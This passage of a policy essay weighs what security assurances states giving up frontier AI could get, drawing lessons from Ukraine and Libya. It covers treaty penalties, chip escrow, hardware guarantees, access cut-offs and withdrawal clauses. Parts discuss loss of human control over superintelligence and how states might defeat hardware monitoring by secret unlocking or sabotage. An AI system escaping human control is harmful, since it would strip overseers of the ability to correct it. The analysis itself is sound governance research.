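These numbers are invented, and the argument is weaker as a criticism of alliances than it looks. Most of the risk in the example comes from the race, and a neutral country would face the same war and runaway AI. The wager is bad compared with a world in which nobody races, but it may still be better than neutrality. The argument also depends on AI improving until it can automate its own development. According to the study, the outcome is much harder to predict if progress stalls before then. In that case, relying on a patron's AI might be no worse than relying on its army, as South Korea has done since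 the 1950s.

Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the United Arab Emirates as having made a better bargain. It gave up hopes of full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme to build data centres. In return it got access to advanced models and large investments in infrastructure. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it had money and energy that the Americans wanted. This shows that a middle power can get good terms today, but The Vassal's Wager is about whether a patron would still honour those terms once it no longer needed the money or the energy.

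Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts most of the gloomy premise. It imagines the United States producing as much as 99% of the world's output. It advises friendly democracies to help the United States beat China, but to keep some leverage and insist that American superintelligence be built to refuse orders to crush them. The bargain is unequal, like Ukraine's, but the democracies would at least try to secure their protection before losing their leverage.

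A mutual halt would suit most middle powers better, since they would give up little and the superpowers would stop too. Under MIRI's draft, however, the United States and China could agree to raise the limits. The other members would then have given up their chance to build their own AI and would have no vote on whether the race resumed.

### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

People who write about AI agreements seem to have made little use of Ukraine or Libya. Patell and Guest, whose subject is closest, do not mention the Budapest Memorandum or Libya's disarmament. They cite Libya only for the Obama administration's 2011 argument that its air strikes there were not "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without Congress's approval. They take this as evidence that American law might not restrain a president who wanted to use AI against a rival.

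Scher and colleagues mostly use precedents in which several states accepted limits together, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and START. These are better comparisons for a mutual halt. The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up thousands of warheads under START, but both stayed heavily armed, and neither had to rely on the other for protection.

An even bigger difference is that superintelligence may endanger the state that owns it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists loss of human control over AI as one of three separate dangers of racing. Some Ukrainian leaders thought their warheads made the country a target, but nobody thought the warheads might act on their own. Suppose superintelligence has a 90% chance of working, which would be worth 50 to a state, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would be worth −1,000. Its expected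 value is 45 − 100 = −55. A government that believed those figures would expect to be better off without superintelligence, whatever assurances it was offered in return.

The same danger would deter cheating, since a state that broke the halt would also suffer in a disaster. Russia ran no comparable risk when it seized Crimea. But the danger deters only governments that believe in it, and Trump's remark about winning suggests that he thinks more about the gains from winning. It also doesn't protect a state that stops alone, which would still suffer from a catastrophe its rival caused.

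The comparison with Ukraine is also weaker for states that have nuclear weapons. China could forgo frontier AI and keep its nuclear arsenal, whereas Ukraine gave up its only possible nuclear deterrent. China would therefore be far safer than Ukraine was, as long as AI cannot neutralise that arsenal. The comparison is closer for most middle powers, which have no nuclear weapons.

Finally, private companies build and own most frontier AI, so a government that agreed to stop building it would have to make them stop as well. Its rivals might not believe that it had, or that the companies were ever separate from it. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power after the company, which is British but owned by Google's parent, built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. A government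 giving up frontier AI would also have to vouch for thousands of engineers who still knew how to build it, whereas Ukraine could count its warheads as they were loaded onto a train.

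## Assurances that an AI agreement could offer

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that would give a state forgoing frontier AI more protection than Ukraine got in 1994 or Libya in 2003. Most have precedents in arms control or commerce, but no government has yet used one to protect a state that gave up AI.

| Device | What exists now | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses agreed in advance | UN sanctions on Iran that could return without a vote | Set penalties for breaking an AI agreement |
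| Staged surrender | Past exchanges such as Ukraine's warheads for fuel | Stages for limiting AI |
| Escrow | Data centres abroad, on commercial terms | A host's right to seize the chips after a breach |
| Hardware limits | Security processors and coded locks on nuclear weapons | AI chips whose rules several states control |
| Shared access | Commercial access, which governments can stop | Access that the supplier cannot withdraw |
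| Legal limits on force | The American War Powers Resolution | A ban on using AI enforcement to change a government |
| Withdrawal | Clauses in most arms treaties | Terms for an AI agreement |

### Responses agreed in advance

The signatories in Budapest agreed to consult but set no deadline and no penalty, so Russia could stay away from talks in 2014 without penalty under the memorandum. Scher and colleagues include deadlines and penalties in their draft treaty for halting work on superintelligence. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the governing council found against it, the council could order closer monitoring, make it give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend sabotage or military strikes on its AI facilities.

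The council is the weak point because the United States and China would each have a veto and could block a finding against themselves. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a fifteen-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most decisions needed only a majority. Smaller states would have been safer under that arrangement, but the superpowers would probably have been less willing to join.

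A veto is less of an obstacle to enforcement if penalties take effect by default. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way. If any participant complained to the Security Council of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

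Patell and Guest cite this as a precedent for automatic penalties, but the penalty was aimed at Iran, the state that had accepted limits. When Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, no clause penalized the United States, and Iran's main remedy was to stop complying. A state forgoing AI would need an automatic penalty for any government that broke its promise to leave that state alone.

Patell and Guest sketch a penalty of that kind, a switch that would cut the power to important American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike, meaning a surprise attack designed to prevent retaliation. But a rival might fake the evidence to disable the data centres, and the United States might build others without the switch. It is also hard to decide whether anyone should be able to cancel the penalty. An aggressive government may find a way to use that power, but without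 it a false alarm could be disastrous.

### Surrender in stages

Libya disarmed within months and waited years for some of its rewards, while Ukraine exchanged its warheads for reactor fuel step by step.

Scher and colleagues describe one possible six-stage path to their treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Next they would send each other confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages cover preparing for superintelligence and eventually building it safely. Each government would therefore have several chances to catch the other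 lying before giving up anything important itself.

The path mostly pairs concessions by one superpower with concessions by the other. Smaller states get a vaguer offer, a pool of shared resources meant to let them benefit from AI without building their own. The stages also end abruptly, since the earlier draft would give members 120 days after the treaty took effect to move all their large clusters of chips into declared facilities. That is about as fast as Libya disarmed, although the chips would stay in the country and their owners could keep using them for permitted work.

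Disarming in stages protects a state's stock of chips better than its position relative to rivals. Suppose that in an unequal bargain a state takes a fifth of its chips out of use every six months in return for payments, and stops after a year because the payments have stopped. It still has 60% of its chips. But if it did no research that year while its rival found methods that need only a third of the computing for the same result, its remaining chips, running the old methods, can do only what 20% of the original stock could do with the rival's methods. Staging works much better if both sides stop their research at the same time.

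### Computing power in escrow

In an escrow, a third party holds assets that the owner forfeits by breaking a promise. Nobody put assets in escrow for the Budapest Memorandum in 1994, and Russia did not know in advance what penalty it would face for an invasion. An escrow would specify from the start how much a party would forfeit and what would trigger the forfeiture.

Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as collateral. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. Money would work less well, because the owner would eventually want it back, and an aggressive government could wait until it was repaid before attacking. The United States could leave chips abroad indefinitely because it could keep using them.

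Suppose that the United States would lose 10 in reputation and 40 in forfeited chips if it broke the promise. If it gained 20 by doing so, it would end up 30 worse off, so it would keep the promise. But if the gain rose to 80, it would end up 30 better off and would break it. The chips held in escrow would then have to be worth more than 70 to keep the promise in its interest.

Patell and Guest reach the same condition in a formal model, in which the promise holds only if the forfeit is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. The other side doesn't have to work out whether the government is aggressive, because a large enough forfeit restrains it either way. The escrow could therefore survive a change of president, but it would fail if the new president saw a bigger gain from breaking the promise than the negotiators had allowed for.

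The gain would probably grow. If it started at 20 and doubled every two years, it would pass 50 after about two years and eight months. After six years it would be 160, and the escrow would have to exceed 150. Meanwhile the chips would wear out and go out of date, so the original 40 would shrink unless the United States kept adding new ones. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the escrow as the American economy grows, and also using assets that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a president seems unlikely to give up world dominance to recover artefacts.

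An aggressive government might also take the chips back by force. If it thought it had an even chance of succeeding, it would count only half their value as a loss, and the escrow in the example would have to exceed 140 instead of 70. The host could guard against this by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed the government attacking anyone. The government would then have to attack the host and its main victim at the same time, which is harder, but the risk of being attacked gives the host a good reason to refuse to hold the chips.

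American companies already build data centres abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates, but the published deals do not require the chips to be forfeited if the United States breaks a promise to another state. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such terms today.

### Hardware that enforces limits

A chip can keep enforcing a rule after the government that agreed to it has left office, whereas Yeltsin could not commit Putin to keeping his promises. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with a second processor that checks what the chip is doing and a protective casing that would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. The processor might, for example, block the training of a model above an agreed size. It would accept new rules only if all or most of the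 participating states had signed them with cryptographic keys, so a new president could not cancel the limits alone. Kravchuk's "blocking button" would have given Ukraine a similar veto.

States could also make each chip depend on an operating licence that expires unless someone renews it. They would have to decide how many major powers must sign each renewal. If one signature is enough, no hostile government can shut down another state's chips, but a major power that cheats can renew its own. If every major power has to sign, any of them can punish a cheat or blackmail the rest. A state that has fallen behind could refuse to sign in order to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Scher and colleagues mention similar licences, and switches that would let the United States and China shut off each other's clusters, but they left both out of their draft.

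Rivals would need to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each build a processor and that the chip run only when the two agree, which might raise the extra cost from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every thousand. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, but if only 100 were sabotaged, the chance would be about 10%. Such inspections would offer some protection against secret large-scale training, which takes thousands of chips, but little against the theft of a model, for which one faulty device may be enough.

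The most dangerous failure would be for one state to secretly learn to unlock its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any update, leaving everyone else bound by the old rules. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only proved what they were doing and blocked nothing. A government could then cheat more easily, but the others could resume their own work as soon as they noticed.

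Engineers already make security processors and tamper-resistant casings for commercial use, but nobody has combined them into a device that rival governments trust. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such a device could take several years to develop. Even then, a country with its own chip factories could go back to making chips without the device, although the other governments would have some time to react.

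Patell and Guest extend the idea to weapons. A missile could carry a lock that disables it over a rival's territory. The lock would only have to detect the missile's location, which is much simpler than judging who started a war. It would reassure the rival only if most of the American arsenal had it and the United States could not secretly build missiles without it.

### Shared access to AI

Libyan officials expected the end of sanctions to revive their whole economy, but nobody had promised them that. An AI agreement could specify the rewards for joining. Under the halt proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and wealthier members would help poorer ones with the costs of joining. Members could also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out.

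A reward that arrives continuously is easy to stop, as Ukraine found when Russia cut off its gas in 2006 and 2009. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could also cut off access to AI. On 2 June, a White House executive order set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release and expressly created no licensing requirement, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

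Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish its order. Export law normally covers transfers of technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply that law to the mere use of a model. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that both models returned on 1 July.

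The United States cut off the whole world's access to those models with a single unpublished order, days after disclaiming any power to license models. It broke no assurance, because it had not promised the models to any foreign government. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to foreign customers as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI." Most of those customers could switch to another model for three weeks, but a state that had closed its own programme in return for American access might have had no comparable substitute.

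Aarne and Petrie suggest a partial remedy. The supplier would load its model onto secure chips belonging to the other state. The chips would be set up so that the owner could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the supplier could not take the model back. The other state could then use it in private for as long as the chips lasted. The supplier could still withhold the next model, so in an unequal bargain the copy would soon be out of date. In a mutual halt, it would keep its value much longer because nobody would be building a better one. But no one could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

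### Legal limits on the use of force

In 2011 the Security Council did not say when the bombing of Libya had to stop. Under America's War Powers Resolution of 1973, however, a president who uses force without Congress's approval must report it within 48 hours and end the hostilities within 60 days. This limit did not end the bombing, because Obama denied that the air strikes were "hostilities". In June 2011 the House of Representatives voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, but the operation continued.

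Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president to consult it, or even get its approval, before any first strike. Members introduced bills to tighten the law in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none passed. The 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, whereas an attack using advanced AI might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert operations are another gap, since a president can sometimes inform only eight leaders of Congress, or inform the intelligence committees afterwards. Stronger rules would make a sudden attack harder to arrange and more embarrassing to defend, but they would not help if Congress wanted the attack too.

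Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would limit the use of force. As a last resort, members could attack facilities developing superintelligence, but they could not use this as a pretext to overthrow a government, take territory or seize resources. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and the conditions for ending the attack, and stop once they were met. Under these rules, the coalition in Libya would have openly broken the treaty when it abandoned the conditions it had first set for Qaddafi.

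An attacker could describe almost any strike as aimed at AI, much as NATO described its last strikes in Libya as protecting civilians. Only the governing council could reject that description, and the two states most able to carry out such strikes could each veto its decision. Members would also agree not to treat a permitted strike as aggression or retaliate for it. A weak state that signed would therefore give up some of its protection under the UN Charter.

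### The right to withdraw

The right to leave an agreement protects a state only if the state can still resume what it gave up. Iran could resume the nuclear work it had limited when Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal, but Ukraine had no nuclear arsenal to return to when Russia invaded in 2014.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends letting a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke assumes that China and NATO members have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, and that a country outside the agreement then gets enough chips to reach the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when construction began could resume in time to stay ahead.

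Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The START treaty required six months and the Washington Naval Treaty two years, though START's successor, New START, required only three months.

Finke would include a withdrawal clause only so that members could keep up with an outside country, and would leave it out if no outsider could build frontier AI. A state worried about betrayal by another member would want the clause even then, and might find four months a long time to wait while a cheat pressed ahead. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers such a state some help by letting it suspend its own obligations if another's serious breach radically changes every party's position. But the state would first have to show that the breach had happened.

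Finke would also end the whole agreement after five years unless the members agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years. This may protect a nervous state more than the notice period does. At the 2% yearly risk of betrayal used earlier, the chance of being betrayed is just under 10% over five years, compared with 33% over twenty. But the state would have to be able to restart at the end, and in an unequal bargain it would be five years behind by then.

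Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder, because they fear that one country will leave in order to race and that others will follow. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and spend that time handing over or permanently disabling its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the other members could still attack its facilities if it worked towards superintelligence. The same rules would apply to a member that left because another had cheated. It would end up with fewer chips than it had as a member, so the right to withdraw would give it no protection against betrayal.

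### Current diplomacy

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham bases his case for urgency partly on a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

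The British government wants this agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). It will have to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. The published outline contains no request that states forgo frontier AI and no promise to those that do. "Beneficial use" could become a commitment to share access, but it is only a heading so far.

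Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them, and that the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included this.

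After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents. Such talks and declarations resemble the early stages of Scher and colleagues' path. But the main security assurance in the opening stage is a promise not to be the first to attack the other country's power grids or hospitals with AI, and no such promise by either country appears in the public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting.
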